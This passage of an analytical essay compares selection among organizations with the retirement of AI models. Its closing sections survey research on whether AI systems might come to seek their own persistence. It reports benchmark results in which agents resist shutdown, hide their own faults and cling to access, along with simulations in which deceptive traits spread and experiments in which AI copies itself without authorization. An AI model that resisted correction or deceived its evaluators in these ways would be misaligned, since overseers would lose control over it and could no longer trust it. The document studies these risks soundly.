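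The Bureau of Mines lasted longer after losing a large part of its purpose, surviving for over 20 years until it lost the support of Congress. Boin and colleagues describe it as an agency for the safety of mine workers that survived the creation of a rival with the same mission in 1973. It still had other work, since Lewis classes it as a science agency. In 1995 a new Republican majority denied it funding, and it closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs.

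Such cases are memorable because the agencies should have closed sooner, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Lewis estimated that agencies designed to be temporary closed at about 3.7 times the rate of other agencies. Among the New Deal organizations, the eight that provided emergency relief lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the rest. The eight established by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average. The two groups may overlap, and if they do, weak legal protection could partly explain why the relief organizations were short-lived. Still, if every agency strove to survive and usually succeeded, temporary agencies would not close so much faster than permanent ones.

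### Survival as a kind of fitness

Biologists usually measure fitness by offspring, which most organizations do not have. Some philosophers and biologists argue that lasting a long time can count as fitness too. Frédéric Bouchard used the example of the quaking aspen, which spreads by sending up new stems from shared roots. One aspen grove in Utah has lasted for thousands of years as a single clone, and counting its offspring would miss most of its success. In 2014 Ford Doolittle argued that natural selection can work through survival alone, and Pierrick Bourrat used simulations to argue that selection requires neither reproduction nor inheritance.

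Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen later proposed that selection can favor any pattern that persists, whatever keeps it going. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) says this view treats reproduction as only one of several ways a pattern can last. A hospital's admission procedure is such a pattern, since it can stay the same even if every nurse who carries it out is replaced.

*Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) compares two simulated populations in which patterns form at random and later expire. In one, all patterns have the same lifetime, and the population stays varied. In the other, some patterns last longer and come to dominate, even though no rule rewards them and none copies itself from a template. In the earlier example, rigid organizations came to make up three-quarters of the population for much the same reason. The simulation does not show that differences in lifetime can keep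 producing new and more complex patterns.

Another simulation suggests that survival alone may achieve little. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) tested Doolittle's idea on simulated ecosystems that each began with 500 individuals of several species. No new species could appear, and an ecosystem ended if chance fluctuations reduced its population to zero. Average biomass and diversity rose over time, but only because many of the ecosystems with low values had died out.

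Doolittle argues in response to this kind of result that survivors have more time to acquire further protection. Suppose an organization with a safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and one without it has a 30 percent chance. Each year it survives, either organization has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a new safeguard by chance. The protected organization has about a 15 percent chance of acquiring one before it fails, compared with about 4 percent for the unprotected one. Protection can therefore build up without copying.

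Survival without reproduction builds up protection slowly. It can favor simple traits, such as owning a building, but it is unlikely to assemble anything complex by accident. If a defense had five further parts and was useless until all five were in place, only about 1 in 12,000 of the protected organizations would ever complete it. Each success would also disappear with the organization that achieved it, whereas in cumulative selection copies of the organization would carry it into the next round.

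Efforts to survive can be deliberate, however. People bring to an organization the ability to foresee a threat, plan for it and ask others for help, so a museum can acquire a fundraising department in one decision. Selection among organizations does not have to produce this ability and at most needs to favor the organizations whose members use it.

### How far the evidence goes

The evidence on federal agencies best supports two explanations for persistence: outside support and selection based on features that founders gave the agencies. Closures followed changes in who held power, and agencies with a legal basis lasted longer. The view that agencies persist through striving alone is harder to defend than when Kaufman wrote, because agencies close often enough for selection to matter and temporary ones usually close. Striving alone could still explain the persistence of old agencies in executive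 departments, since selection has removed very few of them for decades.

Small businesses fail much more often than large ones, so selection has more opportunity to change which kinds remain. Owners' willingness to accept low returns affects which businesses survive, and in Yang and Aldrich's survey of new ventures, those whose founders took steps such as joining a trade association failed less often. Selection therefore probably favors some kinds of effort. But founders take most of these steps to make a business work, and a business that works tends to survive whether or not its founder was aiming for survival.

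The simplest explanation is that selection favors persistent organizations even if none of them strive to survive, since this requires only lasting differences that affect failure. That is a good reason to consider it first, but it does not prove that old organizations lack a drive to survive. A better test would use records from each organization's first year onward, such as spending on lobbying and fundraising, and would include organizations that later closed. If first-year spending predicted survival but did not grow afterward, the better explanation would be that selection favored organizations that strove from the start. If spending grew in nearly every organization, including those in no danger, selection would not be needed to explain the striving.

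## What the market keeps and discards among deployed AI products

Few organizations leave records that run from their first year to their last. Companies that sell access to AI models publish more complete records of their products, because customers need to know when a model will stop working. We can use these dates to study whether AI products last or disappear for the same reasons as organizations, though the answer depends partly on what counts as one product.

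### Weights, products, lineages and ways of building agents

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training. A company can charge people to use the weights, put them inside a product such as ChatGPT, or train them further to make a new model. People also build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, by adding instructions and software to a model. An AI lineage, or model family, is a series of models that inherit weights, data, training recipes or behavior from earlier ones.

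| What could be selected | How people copy it | How people vary it | How it goes out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Duplicate the file exactly | Train it further or compress it | Everyone who has the file stops running it |
| A product | Imitate its features | Change its model, price or interface | The company closes it |
| A lineage | Make successors from its weights, data or methods | Change the training between versions | Developers stop making successors |
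| A way of building agents | Reuse the instructions and software | Rewrite them | Builders switch to another way |

Whether anything has failed can depend on the unit being considered, as with a company and its divisions. On October 8, 2026, Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had dropped one set of weights, but the lineage had gained a new version and the service was still running.

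Behavior can also pass between models that share no weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs, and the new model picks up some of the old one's behavior, possibly including its mistakes. The developer only needs to be able to send the old model questions, so a rival can copy some of the behavior of a model whose weights are secret. A withdrawn model's behavior may persist in models trained on its outputs, much as a bankrupt company's methods can survive at the competitor that hires its staff.

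### Inheritance among open models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the links studied were fine-tunes, in which a developer trains an existing model further. Developers also compress models, attach small add-ons called adapters, and merge several models into one. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own.

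Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata, the labels that record details such as a model's license, languages and task. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than either was like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each fine-tuned model would differ from the parent in its own way. The developers must have been changing their models in similar directions.

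For example, base models often support many languages, while their fine-tunes tend to list one or a few, usually including English. If a parent lists ten languages and each of its five offspring lists only English, the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers differences between parents and offspring as well as change within survivors. English-only models could become common this way even if they were no more likely than others to stay in use or have offspring.

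Licenses changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–offspring pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Some developers may not have read the original license. The offspring's documentation was also about half as long as the parent's on average.

The study provides little evidence about selection, because a model can stay on the site for years without anyone using it, and a snapshot omits models that people have deleted. Metadata may also not reflect changes in how a model behaves. The family trees contain only links that developers declared, so they do not show distillation.

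### How long developers keep a model

The largest developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. When the developer shuts down a model, those requests fail unless the developer redirects them. The table's shutdown dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI and Google. Its release dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations* and from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support. For Anthropic's models, the table uses the date in the model's technical name, which can be slightly earlier than the release.

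| Model | Developer | Start | API shutdown | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
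| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | August 2026 | October 2026 (redirected) | 2 |

A table of withdrawn models makes lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, whether or not they are. A model released in 2026 can appear in it only if its developer withdrew it quickly. The table leaves out an OpenAI model for comparing texts, released in January 2022, because that model is still available.

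A fairer method is to follow every model released in the same year. endoflife.date lists 41 OpenAI models released in 2025, including variants for speech, images and programming. By late November 2026, OpenAI had shut down 18 of them and set a shutdown date for 19 more. The four without a shutdown date were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and two models whose weights anyone can download. The 41 cases are not independent, though, because OpenAI often withdraws several variants on the same day.

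### Why developers replace old models

Newer models quickly match older ones at a much lower price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for another. The rate depends on the test and the level of performance.

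Suppose a model is the cheapest of its quality when it comes out, and its price never changes. After 16 months, the lifetime of GPT-5, it would cost about 31 times as much as the cheapest model of equal quality if the lowest price for that quality fell 13-fold a year, and nearly 9 times as much if it fell 5-fold. Its developer could cut the price, but the cost of running the model would limit how far.

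In an earlier review, Epoch AI noted that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A company can therefore hardly keep an advantage unless it offers better models or something else that customers value, such as a better connection to the software they already use.

Old models also occupy computers that new ones could use. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, also to preserve capacity. *Deprecation notice* quotes OpenAI as saying that an earlier round of shutdowns was meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

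When a developer closes a model, it is deciding how to use its own resources. It may close a model that still has paying customers if it expects to earn more by running another on the same computers. A profitable independent company would not normally close for that reason.

### Switching costs

Customers can have good reasons to stay with an old model. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for one, and a new model would do the same work for $200. If rewriting and testing its software would cost $20,000, the switch would take 25 months to pay for itself. Most of the OpenAI models released in 2025 will not last that long, so the company might have to switch again before recovering the cost. It could sensibly wait until the old model's developer turned it off.

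Data location rules, as well as price, can make it hard for customers to switch models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a developer of a family wellness app explained that its data had to stay in Canada, while the recommended replacements seemed to run only in other regions or worldwide. AI companies try to reduce such problems by giving notice before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Business customers of ChatGPT can also keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

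Switching costs may matter more for models that customers run themselves. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customize. They warned that removing the models later would take years.

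The politicians who made that forecast want to restrict these models, so they had a reason to stress how hard removal would be. The forecast is still plausible, because a company that has customized a model would have to repeat much of that work with another one, and the model's Chinese developer cannot force the company to switch by shutting the model down.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

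Users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. According to OpenAI (2026), some needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls that style people-pleasing.

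OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, ending a reprieve of about six months. It noted that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes people on free plans, who could not choose it, the share was higher among those who could. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says some business customers kept it in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3. It is due to leave the API in January 2027.

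VentureBeat reported one observer's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That would be persistence through outside support, which does not require the model to wish to continue.

Some of what users liked about GPT-4o survived after OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI used their complaints to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A researcher who tracked only GPT-4o's weights would record the withdrawal but miss that OpenAI had carried part of the model's style into later ones.

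Retiring a model is also easier to reverse than the death of an organization. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make the models publicly available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request. It did not promise this access for every model. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them, and noted that Opus 3 had raised concerns about preserving models fairly and at scale. If Anthropic restored such a model after ten years, its weights would be unchanged, whereas a company that reopened after ten years would have lost most of its staff and routines.

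### A simulated market for arithmetic

Retirement records cannot separate the effects of customers' choices from those of developers' plans. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, avoided this problem by simulating a market in which bankruptcy determined which agents survived. In each run, 20 agents answered five-digit multiplication problems for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

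In two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the first, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the second, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token, or small piece of text, they wrote. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third setup, without money, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each setup ten times.

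| Setup | Correct answers, first and last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37, 94 | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37, 10 | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38, 67 | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

In the market with fines, an agent that was right 37 percent of the time lost an average of 215 units a round, and it needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer but made more mistakes, because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator," while those in the market with fines included instructions for agents to double-check their work.

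No agent knew the payment rules or learned how well it had performed, so none could have been trying to survive. The survivors happened to have the right prompts, just as Alchian's successful travelers happened to choose the right road. The experiment also shows that selection for one trait can change another that nobody pays for.

Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points under random removal, about half as much as in the market with fines. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance, but rewording may also tend to make prompts more careful. Comparing the market with fines to random removal is therefore the better measure of selection, and accuracy ended 27 points higher with fines. This comparison may still understate the effect, because random removal replaced two agents a round while fines replaced fewer than one, so rewording had less opportunity to improve prompts in the market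 with fines.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the rules. Few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the results from the market that charged for tokens apply better to work that customers cannot or do not bother to check.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, each played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writer on the version most of the audience preferred. The next table covers a variant of the training in which the writer also learned to predict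 the audience's reasons.

The trained models outperformed their earlier versions in all three tasks, though sometimes only slightly. El and Zou used another model to look for harmful content before and after training.

| Content | Qwen, before and after (%) | Llama, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7, 29.9 | 23.0, 25.0 |
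| Disinformation in elections | 5.7, 7.2 | 5.1, 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6, 1.9 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7, 4.8 | 7.8, 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

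El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). False claims can explain only a little of this advantage, because training added misrepresentation to only about three in every thousand descriptions. Exaggeration that the checking model did not flag might explain more. Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate, yet they won barely more often than before. The increase in falsehoods therefore looks more like a side effect of training than the main reason the models won.

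Training changed every writer in this study, and none was eliminated. Selection took place among messages, and training adjusted the writers' weights to reproduce features of the winning ones.

### Whether customers reward reliability or its appearance

Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favors reliable organizations because clients prefer them. That argument applies to AI products only if customers notice when an answer is wrong. The two final populations of arithmetic agents can illustrate how much checking customers might need to do.

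Suppose a market charges one unit per token and fines wrong answers 500 units, but only when the customer checks them. If customers check a share q of answers, a careful agent that writes 443 tokens and errs 6 percent of the time pays an average of 443 + 30q units per answer. A terse agent that writes 160 tokens and errs 90 percent of the time pays 160 + 450q. The careful agent pays less only if customers check more than about 67 percent of answers. If the fine were 5,000 units, checking 7 percent would be enough.

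Markets should reward reliability when buyers can easily check a product or when its mistakes hurt the seller. A programmer can often run tests on a model's code, but someone who asks for a product recommendation may never learn that a better product existed. In that case, a seller can gain more from a confident and friendly answer than from a correct one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of pressure as a risk factor and warns that selection by the people who deploy and use agents can produce undesirable behavior.

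### Which findings about organizations carry over

The liability of newness does not hold for OpenAI's models. None of the 41 released in 2025 shut down in its first seven months. Twelve (29 percent) closed or were due to close within a year of release, and 25 of the remaining 29 (86 percent) in their second year. US establishments that opened in 2013 closed at rates of 20 percent in their first year and 13 percent in their second. Notice periods protect a new model, and cheaper and better ones overtake it as it ages, so the pattern is closer to obsolescence. Models that developers abandon before release might show a liability of newness, but these lists omit them, just as official registers omit failed attempts to start a business.

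Large organizations are protected partly by their reserves. A model has no reserves, but its developer does, and a rich developer can keep an unprofitable model running longer than a poor one could. The liability of smallness may therefore apply to AI companies. The retirement lists do not include user numbers or running costs, however, so they cannot show whether popular models last longer.

Inertia affects weights and products differently. A fixed set of weights is completely inert, and customers value this because software they have tested will not suddenly be running on a different model. Hannan and Freeman define inertia relative to the pace of change in the surroundings, so fixed weights become more inert the faster other models improve, and developers eventually discard them for that reason. A product can survive if its developer replaces the weights but keeps the name and interface.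 Replacing the weights is a core change by most definitions, and customers' complaints about GPT-5 suggest that it can be disruptive even when the name and interface stay the same.

The evidence on whether specialized models last longer is also mixed. Fine-tunes on Hugging Face tend to support fewer languages than their parents, but this does not show that they last longer. OpenAI shut down the programming versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in July 2026, before any of the general versions, and directed most of their users to a newer general model. Resource partitioning theory predicts that specialists can survive by serving customers whom large generalists leave unserved, but OpenAI owned both kinds of model, and the general model could do the specialized models' work.

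Developers' decisions replace market selection most completely for models that customers have fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI shuts these down together with the model they came from. If 100 companies have fine-tuned the same model, all 100 versions stop on the same day, however well each one works. A company that has fine-tuned a model with downloadable weights can keep it for as long as it has the computers to run it.

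## Whether selection would make AI systems seek their own persistence

None of the agents in the simulated arithmetic market could have been trying to survive, but other AI systems might try to, for example by resisting a shutdown. One argument for expecting this is based on what pursuing a goal requires, and another is based on competition between systems.

### Goals and competition

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with a goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot told to fetch coffee, which cannot do so once it has been switched off.

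Suppose a scheduling agent's only goal is on-time deliveries. It predicts that it will manage 90 next month and that its replacement would manage 60. The agent then has a reason to stay on, because staying would mean 30 more on-time deliveries, even if it places no value on its own existence. If it predicted that the replacement would also manage 90, it would not have this reason.

An agent also has less reason to resist being switched off when it is unsure of its goal. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed an agent that can either act or let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the agent is certain that its action is worth 10 points, and the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten, it loses one point on average by deferring. If it thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 20, it expects to lose 2 points by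 acting and to gain 6 by deferring to a human who knows which outcome would occur.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a similar prediction without relying on any system's goals. He argued that competition will spread traits that get AI systems copied and kept, including self-preservation and the accumulation of resources. This mechanism needs a population and repeated copying, while Omohundro's reason could apply to a single new system.

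In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures and says arguments like Omohundro's rest on contested assumptions. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every situation, while programmed goals are narrow and depend on context. He also points out that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose chess moves, so they are weak evidence about an agent that could cancel its own shutdown.

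### Breeding and going feral

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich made much the same distinction between domestication and "going feral" in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Both groups think that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon that could happen and how much protection breeding offers.

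Müller and coauthors consider livestock breeding a poor guide to selection among AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, livestock breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over which animals reproduced. AI developers select for intelligence, which may weaken their control over which systems reproduce.

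Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 20 of which resist shutdown, and keeps the 50 that do best at long tasks. If resistance is unrelated to ability, about 10 of the 50 will resist, and the share stays at about 20 percent. If the trait that makes a model resist also helps it finish long tasks, 15 of the 20 might be kept, which raises the share to 30 percent. The developer can also test for resistance and reject the models it catches, but it has to catch at least 7 of the 15 to bring the share below 20 percent.

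In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that companies, regulators and customers want obedient systems, and that developers retrain models that misbehave. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose coding agents rewrite themselves, keeps agents largely based on their scores on tests that people chose.

Müller and coauthors object that anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and that some users will select for engagement or for attacking others. Boudry answers that these users are still breeding the models, much as thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes. Their varied aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. This is a good reply as long as people choose which copies to make. Even then, a model bred to hold users' attention could spread widely and do harm.

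In the letter *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argued that *Evolvable AI* had overstated how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because evaluators have to judge complex systems by their behavior and can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Over 10 million tasks, that failure would occur about 100 times.

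Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or onto other computers without authorization. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They add that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

The experiments are good evidence that breeders could lose control of copying, but they do not show that self-preserving systems would then outnumber others. Precaution is a reason to regulate self-copying, which Boudry also supports, but it is not evidence of how soon the danger will arrive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot act on the line between breeding and an ecosystem until it can be measured. One possible measure is the share of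 running copies that no person approved.

### When helping humans is an advantage

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what selection would favor if humans did not choose every copy but did help AI systems recover from failures. In their model, a lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either uses some of its resources to serve humans or uses all of them to copy itself.

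If humans give no rewards in normal times, and s is above 1/2, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r, where r = 2s − 1.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of a lineage's instances that help humans |
| p | Chance that a generation brings a failure affecting the whole lineage |
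| c | Fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping |
| s | Chance that humans restore a helpful instance after a failure; for other instances the chance is 1 − s |
| r | Difference between those two chances |
| hA | Copies per instance that the lineage can restore by itself |
| hH | Extra copies for each instance that humans restore |

The simplest case has humans restoring only the helpful instances (s = 1) and a lineage that cannot restore itself (hA = 0). In a normal generation the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − fc, and after a failure it keeps a number of copies proportional to f. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth. Leaving out constants, this is

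p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc).

Setting the slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), so f = p/c. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.05, the favored share is 40 percent.

Over 50 generations with one failure, a lineage that never helps goes extinct. One that always helps ends with 0.95⁴⁹, or 0.08, times the copies it would have had if helping did not reduce copying. One that helps 40 percent of the time ends with 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.4, or 0.15, times that number.

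The formula's second term covers restoration that reaches unhelpful instances by mistake, and its third covers the lineage's ability to restore itself. Both make helping less valuable. The table gives the favored share with p still at 0.02 and c at 0.05.

| Humans' accuracy, s | hA/hH = 0 (%) | hA/hH = 0.2 (%) | hA/hH = 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

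Selection could also lead lineages to protect themselves, even if no system wants to survive. In the example with perfect accuracy, helping takes 5 percent of an instance's resources and yields hH copies after a failure, or 20hH copies per unit of resources. If a unit spent on the lineage's own backups and repairs would restore more copies than that, selection favors dropping help altogether. The lineage would still give up 2 percent of its resources, but humans would no longer benefit.

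### What the result assumes

The formula applies only when failures strike all of a lineage's instances at once, successors reliably inherit behavior, and humans can tell which instances helped. If rewards during normal times were large and well targeted enough to outweigh the disadvantage of helping, selection would instead favor helping all the time.

Lo and Zhao also assume that instances act independently, which is doubtful for copies that share weights. If all of a lineage's instances acted alike in each generation, the lineage could not protect itself by mixing the two behaviors. By the model's arithmetic, the favored share would then rise from 40 to 100 percent when the lineage cannot restore itself, and fall from 20 percent to zero when hA/hH is 0.2.

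Selection may also be too slow to matter. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to come close to the favored share. If each generation lasted three months, 600 generations would take 150 years. Nobody has good estimates of p, c or the restoration capacities, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

People may stop checking which systems helped before restoring them, because checking takes effort and those who do not check can enjoy the benefits too. If people restored instances indiscriminately, the size of a lineage that always helped, relative to a self-directed one, would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value over 50 generations. Lo and Zhao show that even where selection favors some help, the help may be too little for the human population to survive.

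### Systems that design their successors

AI systems increasingly help build later ones, so changes between generations may be large and deliberate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs in which each program designs its successors. Humans decide how much computing power each program receives, and that amount determines its fitness.

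Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A program with a fitness of 2 whose successors all have a fitness of 0.5 leaves 0.125 copies after five generations, while a line that stays at 1.2 leaves about 2.5. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Winter similarly argued that firms have to keep their habits long enough for selection to act on them.

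If a program can get more computing power by misleading the evaluators than its real ability would earn, selection favors both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. In this model, trying to preserve itself would gain a program nothing unless it led people to give the program more computing power.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models with sets of "beliefs." Each belief has a test score and a true value to the world, and models whose beliefs score well leave more copies. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. When scores were unrelated to true value, 35 percent of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with 25 percent expected at the start. No beliefs ended up deceptive when scores matched true value perfectly.

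In another version, Eicher drew 10 percent of beliefs from a deceptive group, and 32 percent ended up deceptive. Some of that increase may come from the definition of deceptive, since a belief from the neutral group also counted if its score was slightly positive and its value slightly negative. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined mutation, better evaluators and tests that changed over time.

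Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that when an agent judges its own changes against the wrong target, trying more variants only brings it to the wrong behavior sooner. A self-preserving trait could spread in the same way if it happened to raise test scores.

### What AI agents do when a decision affects them

In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured self-preservation in 15 models from six developers. They counted any behavior that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated human gives an agent with software tools a decision to make about itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report its own faulty dose checks even though doing so will get it deactivated.

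Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 percent of those cases the human did not get the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The rate also varied across the nine types of decision. Agents resisted most often, 69 percent of the time, when asked to give up access or computing power. They resisted reporting their own faults second most often, and accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. The 46 scenarios were designed to put strong pressure on the agent, and two of the nine types had only two scenarios each, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents resist in ordinary use.

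Zhang and colleagues tested what the agents were protecting by comparing scenarios that involved the same decision but differed in who would lose from it.

| Decision | When the agent bears the cost (%) | Otherwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector that will monitor the agent, or someone else | 21 | 7 |
| Take a test on which a high score leads to the agent's deletion, or changes nothing | 24 | 5 |
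| Apply a cost-cutting rule that removes the agent, or an ordinary tool | 51 | 64 |

The first two comparisons suggest that some agents act against a change because it affects them. In the third comparison, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as they protected themselves. A coding agent asked to delete its own memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but it resisted in 54 percent of episodes when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

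Omohundro's argument fits some of these results. When the work would get done without the agent, the share of episodes in which it cited the task fell from 12 to about 6 percent, as we would expect from the scheduling example. The share in which it cited its own fate did not change, although a purely practical reason to stay on should have weakened too. That share fell from 10 to 3 percent when the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. However, the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones behind its behavior.

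### Market selection or training

Zhang and colleagues found large differences in self-preservation between models, which selection could act on, but they did not measure whether self-preserving models gained more users or successors. The record of retired models suggests that developers often decide how long a model lasts. If developers dislike self-preservation and train it out, selection works against it.

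Market selection is also an unlikely cause because the behavior changes too much between versions. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate, at 61 percent, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked tenth. In the Price equation, this difference counts as change between parent and offspring rather than sorting. Caution may explain part of the difference, because the newer model handed the decision back to the human in 43 percent of its cases.

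Selection would usually take longer. If a trait starts in 10 percent of models and gives them 20 percent more successors than the rest, it takes about 12 generations to spread to half of all models.

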